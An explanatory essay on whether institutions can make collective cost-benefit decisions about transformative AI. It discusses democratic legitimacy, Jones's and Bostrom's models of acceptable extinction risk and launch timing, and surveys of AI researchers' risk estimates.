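# Can Societies Make Collective Cost-Benefit Decisions About Transformative AI?

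## The claim, and the four steps of a collective decision

Transformative AI is AI that would change the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did, or more. The people who work on it hope for much faster growth and cures for most diseases, but some of them also fear mass unemployment or human extinction. A collective cost-benefit decision about transformative AI would be based on the gains and losses of everyone affected and bind those who act. Some people argue that no existing institution can make such a decision. Others think that institutions could, that markets already do, or that there is no single decision to make.

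The argument reached a wide audience in November 2025, when the CBS programme 60 Minutes interviewed Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. When the interviewer, Anderson Cooper, said that nobody had voted on so large a change to society, Amodei agreed and said he was "deeply uncomfortable with these decisions being made by a few companies". Cooper then asked who had elected him and Sam Altman, the head of rival OpenAI. "No one. Honestly, no one," Amodei replied (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*). The conservative opinion site Townhall mistook the clip for a new interview when it circulated again a year later (*Should Voters Get a Say on AI?*, 2026). At the time of the interview, Congress had passed no law requiring commercial developers to test their models for safety, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous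 path*, so the companies largely policed themselves.

Voters can approve a project whose losses exceed its gains, and an institution can weigh everybody's interests without a ballot. Americans have never voted on a blood thinner, for example, but they elected the Congress that created the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and wrote the standard it applies. Cooper's question about who elected Amodei concerns that kind of authority, not whether anyone has weighed the gains against the losses.

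Cost-benefit analysis is the usual method for the weighing. It compares options by putting their expected gains and losses on one scale, usually money, and summing them. In symbols, the net benefit of an option *a* is

NB(a) = Σᵢ Σₛ p(s | a) · vᵢ(s)

Here *s* runs over the possible outcomes, p(s | a) is the probability of an outcome if society chooses *a*, and vᵢ(s) is what that outcome is worth to person *i*, which is negative if the person loses by it. The formula includes three of the four steps of a collective decision: estimating the outcomes (the *p*), valuing them (the *v*), and adding up the values across people (the sum over *i*). It leaves out the remaining step, binding those who act, without which anyone may ignore the result.

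Standing determines whose gains and losses count, which might mean only citizens, or foreigners and future people as well. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one who decides. A frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models of its day) may calculate carefully and still leave out most of the costs and benefits, because most of the people who stand to gain or lose are neither its owners nor its customers.

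### How an institution does it: the approval of a drug

Suppose a manufacturer wants to sell a new drug against heart attacks in the United States. It first has to test the drug on volunteers, usually ending with large trials that randomly assign patients to the drug or to a placebo or the existing treatment. Suppose the resulting estimate is that for every 1,000 patients, the drug prevents 20 heart attacks and causes 8 serious bleeds. FDA reviewers, sometimes advised by an outside panel, then have to judge how bad a bleed is compared with a heart attack. If a heart attack is twice as bad, the drug prevents the equivalent of 40 bleeds and causes 8, so it passes easily. If a bleed is three times as bad as a heart attack, the drug causes the equivalent of 24 heart attacks and prevents 20, so it fails. Adding up across people is simple here because a benefit to one patient offsets a harm to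 another at the agreed rate, and the patient who bleeds has no veto. The agency then approves or refuses the drug, and a company that ships an unapproved drug across state lines breaks federal law.

The FDA's actual procedure is looser. It mostly weighs benefits against risks by judgement, without a common unit, and leaves out the drug's price. Standing is also narrow, since reviewers chiefly consider the patients who would take the drug. Still, the FDA reaches a decision, and the company has to obey it.

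All four steps are harder for transformative AI than for a drug. Nobody can run a randomized trial of its effects on the world, because there is only one world to test it on. The outcomes to be valued range from extinction to the doubled human lifespan that Amodei has said AI might bring. Transformative AI would affect people who never used it, whereas a drug mostly affects the person who takes it, who could have declined. (Antibiotics are an exception, because each course helps resistant bacteria spread to other people.) The FDA can protect American patients whatever the French regulator approves, but a dangerous AI system built in one country could do harm in every country. Amodei used this last point to argue against a ban in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, a September 2026 interview with CBS News, where he said that other countries, including authoritarian ones, would build the technology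 anyway.

### Three claims of different strength

People who say society cannot decide about AI may mean any of three things, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the others.

The most modest claim is that nobody is currently making a collective cost-benefit decision about transformative AI. A single body that carries out all four steps on behalf of everyone affected would refute it. Some organizations do parts of the work. Anthropic had about 60 research teams in late 2025, by CBS News' count, working on threats, safeguards and economic effects, which is a kind of estimation. The company and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, also asked around 1,000 Americans in 2023 what principles an AI model should follow, which bears on valuing the outcomes. The journalist Garrison Lovely, in Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, calls such exercises "market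 research", since the company alone decides what to do with the answers. Some American states have imposed legal requirements on developers; Rogelberg counted 38 with transparency or safety measures by February 2026. But a duty to disclose doesn't require anyone to judge whether the technology's gains exceed its losses. None of these efforts combines all four steps, so on this evidence the modest claim looks right. It leaves open whether a government that tried would succeed.

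A stronger claim is that existing bodies could not make the decision in time. It compares how long an institution needs with how long remains before the choice has in effect been made. Past laws, treaties and regulators provide evidence about the first, and measurements and forecasts of AI progress provide evidence about the second. In June 2026 Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, likened political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello to another tree. He wrote that in four years AI models had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Four months earlier he had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that representative government might one day have a say in the "constitution" that sets out how Claude should behave, but that he would not do this now because the legislative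 process is "so slow".

Some of the steps can be quick. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026), Landemore, a political theorist at Yale and Oxford, points out that Anthropic used an AI interviewer in 2025 to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries within a week. She proposes to consult hundreds of millions of people in the same way and to draft a global constitution for AI from their answers. She concedes that the sample might be unrepresentative. She also expects the constitution to bind only through reputation, without a court, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights does. Her plan would collect people's values in months, but making the result binding would take decades, so it only partly answers the complaint about speed.

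Developers also partly set the deadline themselves. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to slow down, and argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure if researchers spent it on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend). The same month he told CBS that he could imagine some joint governance by elected governments, and added that this "would be the work of years". The delay he asked for might therefore give researchers enough time but end before governments had finished. Holding every developer to a slower pace also requires someone who can bind them all. That is the last of the four steps, and it would have to be in place before a delay could make time for the others.

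The strongest claim is that no body could make the decision, however well designed it was and however long it had. Past failures cannot establish this, because we learn little about what a better legislature could do from one that never tried or started late. The claim needs an argument of principle. This could be a proof that no aggregation rule (a procedure that turns many people's beliefs or preferences into one verdict) can meet every condition that a fair verdict should meet. It could also be a demonstration that nobody can know the relevant probabilities before the event, or that no authority could hold all states to the result. But a proof that every procedure has some defect would not show that every procedure is useless. The FDA, for example, is loose about units but still decides about drugs. A success on a similar problem would count heavily against the claim, though people will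 disagree about which problems are similar.

### From civilizational competence to the disputes of 2026

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published an early and unusually frank version of the argument in 2014. *AGI outcomes and civilizational competence* asked whether humanity could handle artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do the jobs people do, and in particular one that improves itself. It concluded, "This is not a civilization that should be playing with self-improving AGIs." As evidence, it cited countries' failure to copy even one another's good policies, such as opt-out organ donation, under which people count as donors unless they decline. The essay argued that a civilization that cannot manage this was unlikely to manage something far harder.

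The organ-donation example is weaker now that Wales, England, the Netherlands and Scotland have all moved to opt-out systems, which they did between 2015 and 2021. Their record suggests that governments are slow, which supports the claim about time, but it is only weak evidence that they are incapable.

The essay's reasons for thinking AGI is a harder case have held up better. Controlling a system smarter than its makers poses unprecedented problems, and there may be few attempts before a point of no return, whereas people usually get things right after dozens or hundreds of failures. The essay also cited positional externalities, which arise when a person's payoff depends on how they do relative to others. It used an example from the economist Thomas Schelling. Given the choice, ice-hockey players almost never wear helmets, because going without one helps them see and hear slightly better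 than their opponents, yet nearly all of them would vote for a helmet rule in a secret ballot. When all the players go without helmets, the advantage disappears and they are all in more danger. An arms race between companies or countries has the same structure.

This example shows that separate choices can leave all the players worse off by their own standards, but not that collective choice fails. A league can impose the rule, as the National Hockey League did for new players in 1979, and the players get what they would have voted for. Frontier developers in rival countries have no such authority over them, and the hockey example does not show whether anyone could create one. The MIRI essay did not claim to have settled that question. It acknowledged that humanity had avoided nuclear war, though barely, and had dealt with CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and it said a proper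 answer would take at least a book-length argument.

By 2026 the doubt had spread well beyond specialists. In January Amodei wrote that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that it was unclear whether its social and political systems were ready, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported. At a summit in Delhi the next month, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said that the future of AI could not be "left to the whims of a few billionaires". Steven Boykey Sidley, a columnist at the South African Daily Maverick, replied that this was exactly what was happening. He quoted the technology critic Tristan Harris, who says that the heads of the leading laboratories see an 80% chance of utopia and a 20% chance of the end of humanity, and are willing to take the bet. Harris names none of them in that passage, so the figures are hearsay. If they are accurate, a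 few people have done a cost-benefit analysis using their own probabilities and values, and have counted everyone else's gains and losses without asking them.

In July, over 200 economists and AI researchers, including 17 Nobel laureates, signed "We Must Act Now", a four-sentence appeal for new incentives, guardrails and institutions. Landemore objected that it called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act but mentioned society only as a beneficiary.

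The quarrels of November 2026 turned to what people should be willing to trade. Altman said that a cure for cancer in exchange for "all agency and control and voice in the future" was a terrible sales pitch. Amodei, after denying that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI, wrote that society should never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. Taken literally, both men refuse to weigh self-government against other benefits, which a cost-benefit analysis requires. Lovely objected in Obsolete to the list of options, arguing that a legitimate democratic process would start with whether to build the technology at all, while the consultations so far have asked people only how they would adjust it. Even if all four steps are done correctly, an analysis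 can mislead if "do not build" is not among the options.

### The main positions

Landemore is among those who think new institutions must be built. In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023), she, Sorota and Tang had already called for randomly chosen citizens to help govern AI. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley hold that the cost-benefit analysis governments already use would justify much more protection against catastrophic risks if officials applied it to them.

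A Townhall column argues that markets already aggregate preferences. It says AI is democratic in a way because customers reward the products they want, whereas progress would stop if a fearful electorate voted on every advance. It adds that people's actions often contradict their stated opinions. The hockey players' actions did too, but their secret ballot was the better guide to what they wanted. A purchase shows what a buyer prefers for herself, given what everyone else is doing, but not the costs to people who bought nothing.

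In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, so society would face many ordinary decisions rather than a single large one. Sidley, who wants a public vote, admits that he has no idea what question to put on the ballot. On Narayanan and Kapoor's view, that is because there is no single question to put. Their position depends on AI spreading slowly. If the change came within a few years, as Amodei expects, a handful of early choices by developers and governments could settle much of what society would otherwise have decided later.

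## Weighing faster growth and longer lives against the risk of extinction

Anyone with some starting numbers can work through the first three steps of a collective decision about transformative AI on paper. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has done so twice, and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher and early theorist of the dangers of advanced AI, did so in 2026. Their mathematics is fairly simple, but the highest chance of human extinction that it can justify ranges from zero to just under 100 percent, depending on the values assumed for money, time and a longer life.

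### A gamble on growth

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper published the next year in *American Economic Review: Insights*, Jones (2023) imagines an AI that raises economic growth to a rate *g* of 10% a year, compared with an American average of about 2% over the past 150 years. Each year the AI runs, there is also a risk *d* that it kills everyone. A planner has to choose *T*, the number of years to run it. If people survive those years, they keep their new standard of living permanently.

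To compare extra consumption with lost lives, Jones puts a dollar value on a year of life. He derives it from the value of a statistical life, which is the money people give up for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of that cut. US policy uses a figure of about $10 million. A 40-year-old might live another 40 years, so each year is worth $250,000, or roughly six times what the average American consumes in a year. Jones therefore starts with *v* = 6, where *v* is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption.

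He also has to assume how much good extra consumption does. He begins with log utility, under which every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, whether it takes a person from $20,000 to $40,000 or from $1 million to $2 million. If death counts as zero and a year of life today as *v*, then a year of life after *T* years of fast growth is worth *v* + *gT*. The chance that humanity is still there to enjoy it is e^(−dT). Expected well-being is therefore

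W(T) = e^(−dT) · (v + gT)

Running the AI for one more year adds *g* to the value of life. It also brings a probability *d* of losing everything people have by then, which is *v* + *gT*. The planner should stop when the gain equals the expected loss:

g = d · (v + gT), and so T = 1/d − v/g

With growth of 10%, a yearly risk of 1% and *v* = 6, this gives 100 − 60 = 40 years. In that time, consumption rises by a factor of 55, and the chance of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three. Population size and the discount rate (the rate at which a planner reduces the value of later benefits) do not affect the result, because they scale the gains and the losses equally.

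The planner accepts a one-in-three chance of ending humanity for a surprisingly small gain in expected well-being, from 6 to 6.7, or about 12%. The result is also very sensitive to the yearly risk, *d*. If *d* is 2%, the formula gives 50 − 60, a negative number, and the planner should never switch the AI on. The break-even point is *g*/*v*, or 1.67% a year, so raising *d* from 1% to 1.67% takes the acceptable risk from 33% to zero. Jones calls his two risk figures "completely made up" and thinks the real range of uncertainty surely includes both.

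### Diminishing returns and longer lives

Economists often assume that the benefit of extra consumption falls off faster than it does under log utility. The parameter γ (gamma) measures how fast it falls off, and log utility is the case where γ is 1. When γ is 2, well-being equals a constant minus 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's. For a year of life to be worth 6 today, the constant has to be 7. Unlimited consumption could then raise well-being only from 6 to 7, and the first doubling would provide half of that gain.

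The planner still stops the AI when the value of a year of life reaches *g*/*d* times consumption, or ten times. Under log utility, people must become 55 times richer before they value their lives that highly. With γ at 2, they need to become only 57% richer, which takes 4.5 years and carries a total extinction risk of 4%. With γ at 3, the AI runs for 2.4 years and the risk is 2%.

Jones points out that poor people would be more willing than rich people to take such a gamble. Suppose that two people agree on every probability and have the same attitude to risk (γ = 2), and that everyone's consumption grows at 10%. By his formula, if one of them consumes half the American average, that person would want the AI to run for about 11 years and would accept an 11% chance of extinction. If the other consumes twice the average, that person would not want the AI to run at all.

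Jones tests different values of γ on an extreme case, an AI that delivers infinite consumption at once. If γ is 1 or less, any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for it, which he finds unappealing. This is a good reason to distrust log utility (γ = 1) for very large gains, but it doesn't establish that γ is 2, since nobody has observed people choosing between today's income and one 55 times larger.

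Jones tries that case in a second, richer model, where adopting the AI carries a one-time risk of extinction. Without the AI, consumption grows at 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which corresponds to a life expectancy of 100. With γ at 2, the planner should adopt an AI that brings 10% growth if the risk is below 4.9%. If the AI made consumption infinite, this limit would rise only to 7.1%.

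Longer lives raise the acceptable risk much more than faster growth does. If the AI also halves the death rate, so that people live to 200 on average, the acceptable risk rises from 4.9% to 29%. With γ at 3, it rises from 1.9% to 26.5%. Jones explains that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units". A second century of life is worth about as much as the first, but extra wealth is worth far less to people who are already rich.

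Nearly all of the 29% comes from medicine. By the same formula, an AI that halved the death rate but left growth at 2% would still justify a risk of about 26%. But if researchers could halve the death rate without the dangerous AI, its faster growth would justify a risk of at most about 4%.

Placing more weight on the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk of extinction, depending on whether AI also extends lives. In the richer model, the planner discounts the future by 2% a year, which accounts for both impatience and the chance of dying. Jones lowers this rate to 0.55%, so that distant generations matter more. If AI brings infinite consumption but no extra years of life, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction now destroys more of what the planner cares about. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because later generations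 would live longer too.

That last figure depends on valuing humanity's future by the total well-being it contains. Jones illustrates this with a world in which the same number of people are born every year. Doubling their lifespans doubles the number alive at any time, so a planner who adds up well-being would accept a 50% risk of extinction to achieve it. Jones acknowledges that his method treats the death of 10% of the population and a 10% chance that everyone dies as equally bad. Many people think the second is worse, and a planner who agreed would accept less risk. He also leaves out the options of waiting until the AI is safer or paying to make it safer.

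### Paying to make AI safer

Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?*, assumes that somebody will build the AI and asks how much it would be worth spending to reduce the danger. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than a year of American GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger lies up to twenty years ahead, that value would justify spending around 5% of GDP every year. This estimate gives no weight to future generations.

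Jones checks it against the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount, and he warns against relying on the analogy. By the arithmetic in the last paragraph, a 0.3% risk would have justified giving up $30,000 a person, but Americans gave up roughly $3,400. The comparison is also a weak guide to collective decisions, because much of the loss came from individuals staying at home to protect themselves, and nobody can avoid a dangerous AI that way.

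How much society should spend depends on how far spending reduces the risk. In Jones's baseline case, AI brings a 1% risk of extinction after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. On these assumptions, he calculates that society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade. Halving the value of a life lowers this to 8.3%. Giving some weight to future people, assumed to be as numerous as those now alive, raises it to 29.5%.

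He then ran 10 million simulations, drawing the risk at random between 0% and 2% and varying the effectiveness of spending widely. The average optimal share was 8.1% of GDP, and it was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. In a third of them, the optimal share was zero, mostly when the risk was low and safety work achieved little. In the baseline case, making safety work a fifth as effective reduces optimal spending to zero.

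These shares are hard to reconcile with Jones's own inputs. He assumes that spending can remove at most half of a 1% risk of extinction, and that spending a year's GDP would remove half of that, lowering the risk to 0.75%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 to each person but would cost each $85,000. The mismatch seems to come from the units in Jones's January 2025 draft, which he marked as preliminary. He values a life in years of consumption, but in his equation he counts the cost of only one year of spending, although the period lasts ten years.

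If people pay in all ten years, the same equations put the best share of GDP to spend at zero when the risk is 1%, 8.3% when it is 5%, and 15.8% when it is 10%. Large spending could still be right, because the median estimate in a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. But a 1% risk, which he presents as the cautious case, would not justify large spending under his assumptions about safety work.

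### Surgery or Russian roulette

The other way to reduce the danger is to wait. In 2024 Tom Houlden extended Jones's first paper to allow for pauses during which safety improves. He corrected his post, *‘The AI Dilemma’*, in August 2025 because his code had been settling on local optima (the best choice among near neighbours) and missing better choices further away. With the corrected code, a pause turns out to be worthwhile in some cases. Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) had already described the underlying trade-off between the risk of staying in humanity's present vulnerable state and the risk of moving to a world with advanced AI, which might then protect humanity.

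Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, applies this idea to individual lives. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Bostrom compares building it to a dangerous operation, rather than to Russian roulette as others had. A patient with severe heart disease must decide whether to have the operation, and might die during surgery but will certainly die without it. About 170,000 people already die every day.

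His simplest calculation needs only two numbers. The average person now alive has about 40 years left, which is the global life expectancy of 73 minus a median age of a little over 30, rounded down. The other number is how long people would live if superintelligence cured ageing. Healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries die at a rate of about 0.07% a year, and someone who kept that rate for life could expect to live about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence immediately carries a probability *x* of killing everyone, it lengthens the average life as long as

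(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40, and so x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

The 97% limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence extended average remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom notes that the calculation counts only people who already exist, so it gives no weight to the loss of all future generations. He also sets aside what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds or the possibility that we live in a simulation. He acknowledges that the calculation values a person's thousandth year of life as highly as their next one, and that it considers only two options, launching now or never launching.

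He drops the last of these assumptions first. Suppose that the risk of a catastrophic launch starts at *p*₀ and that safety research reduces it at a steady rate *r*. People die at a rate *m*₀ before the launch (1/40 a year) and *m*₁ after a successful one (1/1,400). The wait that maximizes the average lifespan is

t = (1/r) · ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

If the result is negative, the best choice is to launch at once. If the initial risk is 50% and falls by a tenth every year, waiting the first year is worth it, because the risk drops by five percentage points while 2.5% of people die, half of whom a launch would have killed anyway. The best time to launch is after 9.4 years, when the risk is down to 19%. Another year of waiting would cut the risk by only two points, and about 2% of the population would die in that year who would have survived a launch.

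The best wait before launch is short when safety research is either fast or very slow. If research cuts the risk by 90% a year, the best wait is 1.7 years, because the risk soon becomes small. If it cuts the risk by only 1% a year, waiting achieves so little that the best wait under the formula is zero, even though launching immediately carries a 50% risk of killing everyone.

Discounting leads a planner to wait longer before launching, because the extra centuries of life count for less while an early death counts nearly as much as before. A discount rate of 3% lengthens the wait in the example from 9.4 years to 11.3. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life today, the wait falls to 6.7 years, because each year of delay postpones that better life. When the improvement is large enough, discounting shortens the wait.

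Bostrom then considers that people may value extra years less the more they have. He notes that few would accept a coin flip that doubled their remaining life on heads and killed them on tails. He uses a typical estimate of the strength of this effect from health economics, which brings the wait in the example back up to about 8.4 years. The adjustment is mild enough that someone with these preferences would refuse the coin flip but still accept a 40% chance of immediate death in exchange for a doubled lifespan. Few people seem likely to accept that, so the estimate may not apply to gambles this large.

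In his more detailed models, safety research speeds up once AGI exists, because researchers can study the actual system and use it in their work. After this burst of progress, the work gets harder again. On these assumptions, the best plan is often to hurry towards AGI and then pause for some months or a few years before using it widely, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice to hurry depends on the burst, whose size he assumes and cannot yet measure.

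The best launch date for a person depends on how long they have left to live. In the example with a 50% initial risk, someone with 60 years left would do best if the launch came in about 13 years, whereas someone with ten years left would want it within four months. Many philosophers and some policy analysts also give extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off. Bostrom discusses this weighting only qualitatively, but he concludes that it would make the best launch date earlier, because the old and the sick have less time to wait and the poor and miserable have less to lose.

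Bostrom considers the view that a person who has lived about seventy years has had a full life and gains little from more. This view would favor a later launch by shifting concern to the young, for whom waiting is safer. He rejects it, partly because old people don't seem to hold it. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in return for excellent health.

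### The case against counting only the living

Much of the criticism of Bostrom's paper concerns whose interests it counts. Readers objected that ordinary people want more than a long and pleasant life for themselves. They also want their children to do well and humanity to continue. On this view, the paper's finding that large risks look worthwhile follows almost directly from assuming that only the lifespans of people now alive matter and that only superintelligence can greatly extend them.

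Bostrom has replied that he wouldn't endorse the existing-people view as the whole truth either. He thinks it may be one part of a more complicated view, and that working out what each part implies is a normal way to do philosophy. He adds that governments generally act on an even narrower view, since they care little about people in other countries. Concern for one's family can be a reason to go slower, for the sake of children, or faster, for the sake of ageing parents. In a note at the top of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had planned a second analysis that would include future generations, but put it off because the text was already too long. He warns that it may never appear.

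Bostrom's models assign no value to what humanity's future is worth to people now alive. This is a reasonable way to study one view at a time, but a little concern for posterity changes the answer a lot. If people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely, then in the example with a 50% initial risk they could wait nearly 20 years, compared with 9.4 years if they were selfish. The risk at launch would then be about 6% instead of 19%. Anyone who uses Bostrom's figures to guide policy therefore has to decide first how much people now alive value humanity's future.

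The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects more angrily in *Full speed ahead!* (2026). He calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown conclusions others will draw from his numbers. He thinks an average person, asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, would reject the whole idea, whether the risk was 95% or 1%, but he has no survey to support this. He also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström wants the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, though he stops short of requiring everyone's, which would amount to a ban.

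The comparison with surgery has a serious gap because it leaves out consent. A surgeon who was sure that an operation would lengthen a patient's life would still need the patient's permission. Superintelligence would affect everyone at once, including people who refused it. A calculation of average life expectancy can help people decide whether to consent, but it cannot replace their consent.

Bostrom suggests in a footnote that the probability of doom could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A critic pointed out that the simplest model would then favour killing nearly everyone for the benefit of a few. If a launch killed 97% of people and gave the remaining 3% a life of 1,400 years, the average would be 42 years per person, above the baseline of 40. Bostrom answered that he meant 97% only as the level of risk up to which a launch raises life expectancy, not as an acceptable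 risk, and that his later models take account of other factors. The critic replied that these models have the same flaw at a lower percentage, which seems right as long as they maximize an average. Jones's planner also does not distinguish a partial catastrophe from a chance of a total one.

Both men also treat death as the worst that can happen. Some critics fear that AI could instead leave many people in permanent servitude to the AI or to whoever controls it. If a failed launch were as bad as 1,400 years of life are good, the condition for launching would become (1 − 2*x*) · 1,400 > 40, and the limit would drop from 97% to 49%. Nobody knows how likely such outcomes are, but if they are possible at all, leaving them out makes every limit in these papers too high.

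Another objection is that medicine might conquer ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that this would justify a longer wait. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, he writes, it might make sense to delay the launch by 50 years, since most of them would still be alive to benefit. But he treats this as a special case and never estimates how likely it is, although he gives detailed schedules for the progress of safety research. He has replied that progress against ageing has been slow so far. Since Jones's results also depend mainly on longer lives, the prospects for ordinary medical research may matter more to both calculations than economic growth.

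Neither Jones nor Bostrom explains how anyone could carry out the decision. Jones sets aside the question of how to shut down AI. Bostrom observes that nobody fully controls the timing, and he lists ways a badly designed pause could do harm. Work might move to less scrupulous developers or to the military. A temporary ban might become permanent, or computing power might accumulate during the pause and make the eventual advance more abrupt. For these reasons, he says that his results do not by themselves support any particular policy. He is least troubled by a pause in which a developer with a clear lead uses up that lead working on safety, because this needs no new authority. He adds that the lead is currently only a few months, and it is unclear who has it.

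### How far each assumption moves the answer

Some figures below come directly from the papers, and others come from putting new values into their formulas. The mitigation figures use Jones's published equation except where the table notes a correction.

| Answer sought | Starting answer | Assumption changed | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total extinction risk worth taking for 10% growth, at 1% a year and log utility | 33% | Yearly risk is 2% | 0% |
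| | | Returns to consumption diminish faster (γ = 2) | 4% |
| One-time extinction risk worth taking for 10% growth (γ = 2) | 4.9% | AI brings infinite consumption | 7.1% |
| | | AI halves the death rate | 29% |
| One-time risk worth taking for infinite consumption (γ = 2) | 7.1% | Much less discounting | 3.1% |
| The same, if AI also halves the death rate | 30% | Much less discounting | 91% |
| Share of GDP to spend on safety each year, at a 1% risk | 15.8% | A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
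| | | Spending is a fifth as effective | 0% |
| | | Correction: people pay in all ten years | 0% |
| Risk below which an immediate launch lengthens the average life | 97% | AI adds 20 years of life, not 1,360 | 33% |
| | | Extra years are worth less the more one has | 93% |
| | | Failure is as bad as success is good | 49% |
| Best wait before launch, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth a year | 9.4 years | 3% discount rate | 11.3 years |
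| | | 3% discount rate, and life becomes twice as good | 6.7 years |
| | | AI adds 20 years of life, not 1,360 | 19.5 years |
| | | People give up a tenth of their life expectancy for posterity | 19.6 years |
| | | The person has ten years left to live | 4 months |

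## Estimating the probabilities, and who holds the evidence

Neither Jones nor Bostrom estimates the risk of extinction, so a government using either model would need a figure from elsewhere. It cannot run a trial, but it can survey researchers, check betting markets, or analyze disaster scenarios one at a time. It also needs p(s | a), the probability of each outcome under each option, rather than just an overall chance of disaster. A planner who knows only that the risk is 10% cannot tell whether a pause would lower it to 9% or to 1%.

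### Asking the researchers

The best-known estimates come from AI Impacts, a small research group. Its lead researcher, Katja Grace, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the group's *FAQ*. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), she and her colleagues reported the 2023 answers of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or journals. Of these, 1,321 estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median estimate was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

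The latest results, published in September 2026, come from answers researchers gave in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts e-mailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published at one of six leading venues in 2023. About a tenth replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the general question was now 10% and the mean 18.3%. Across three wordings of the question, 51% of respondents gave a chance of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

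The doubling of the median exaggerates the change in opinion. The mean rose by only about two points. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few people change their minds. DailyAI reported that in 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents had already given at least 10%, depending on the wording of the question.

For a cost-benefit analysis the mean is also the more suitable figure. If one researcher says 0% and another says 40%, a planner who trusts them equally should act as if the risk were 20%. A planner who trusted all the respondents equally would therefore use 18%, though the headlines quote the median. Both 10% and 18% lie between the limits of 4.9% and 29% in Jones's richer model (without and with longer lives), so the choice of average would not change his verdict in either case. (The comparison is rough, because the survey counts permanent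 disempowerment as well as extinction.)

Small changes in a question's wording can produce inconsistent answers. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, respondents gave a median 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or disempowerment. Other respondents were asked only about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans failing to control AI, and their median was 10%. The first question includes every outcome covered by the second, so its probability can't be lower. Chance may explain part of the gap, since different people answered the two questions and many answers were close to the line between 5% and 10%.

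Researchers' answers about dates depend on how the question is worded, and chance cannot explain the difference. In the latest survey, they gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave even odds by 2098. A machine that could do every task could presumably do every job, yet the dates are 56 years apart, and Portfolio reports that the people who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so large. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) puts the gap in 2023 at more than 69 years. A legislature would have to act quickly if it believed the 2042 date, but could leave most of the work to its successors if it believed the 2098 one.

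The numbers change again when people repeat them. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of MIRI described the survey's median as roughly a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all if we keep building it". His wording leaves out disempowerment and adds a condition, continued building, that was not in the question. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, has also called 10% a reasonable estimate, but of the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade, while the survey's general question had no deadline. He added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

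Estimates also depend on who answers. The audience at a public event at Harvard, most of whom presumably came because the subject interested them, gave a median of around 50% on a similar question. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at one Swedish university put the risk at 60–80%. Others thought it was low, and a third group said too little was known to give a number, an answer that a survey accepting only percentages would not record.

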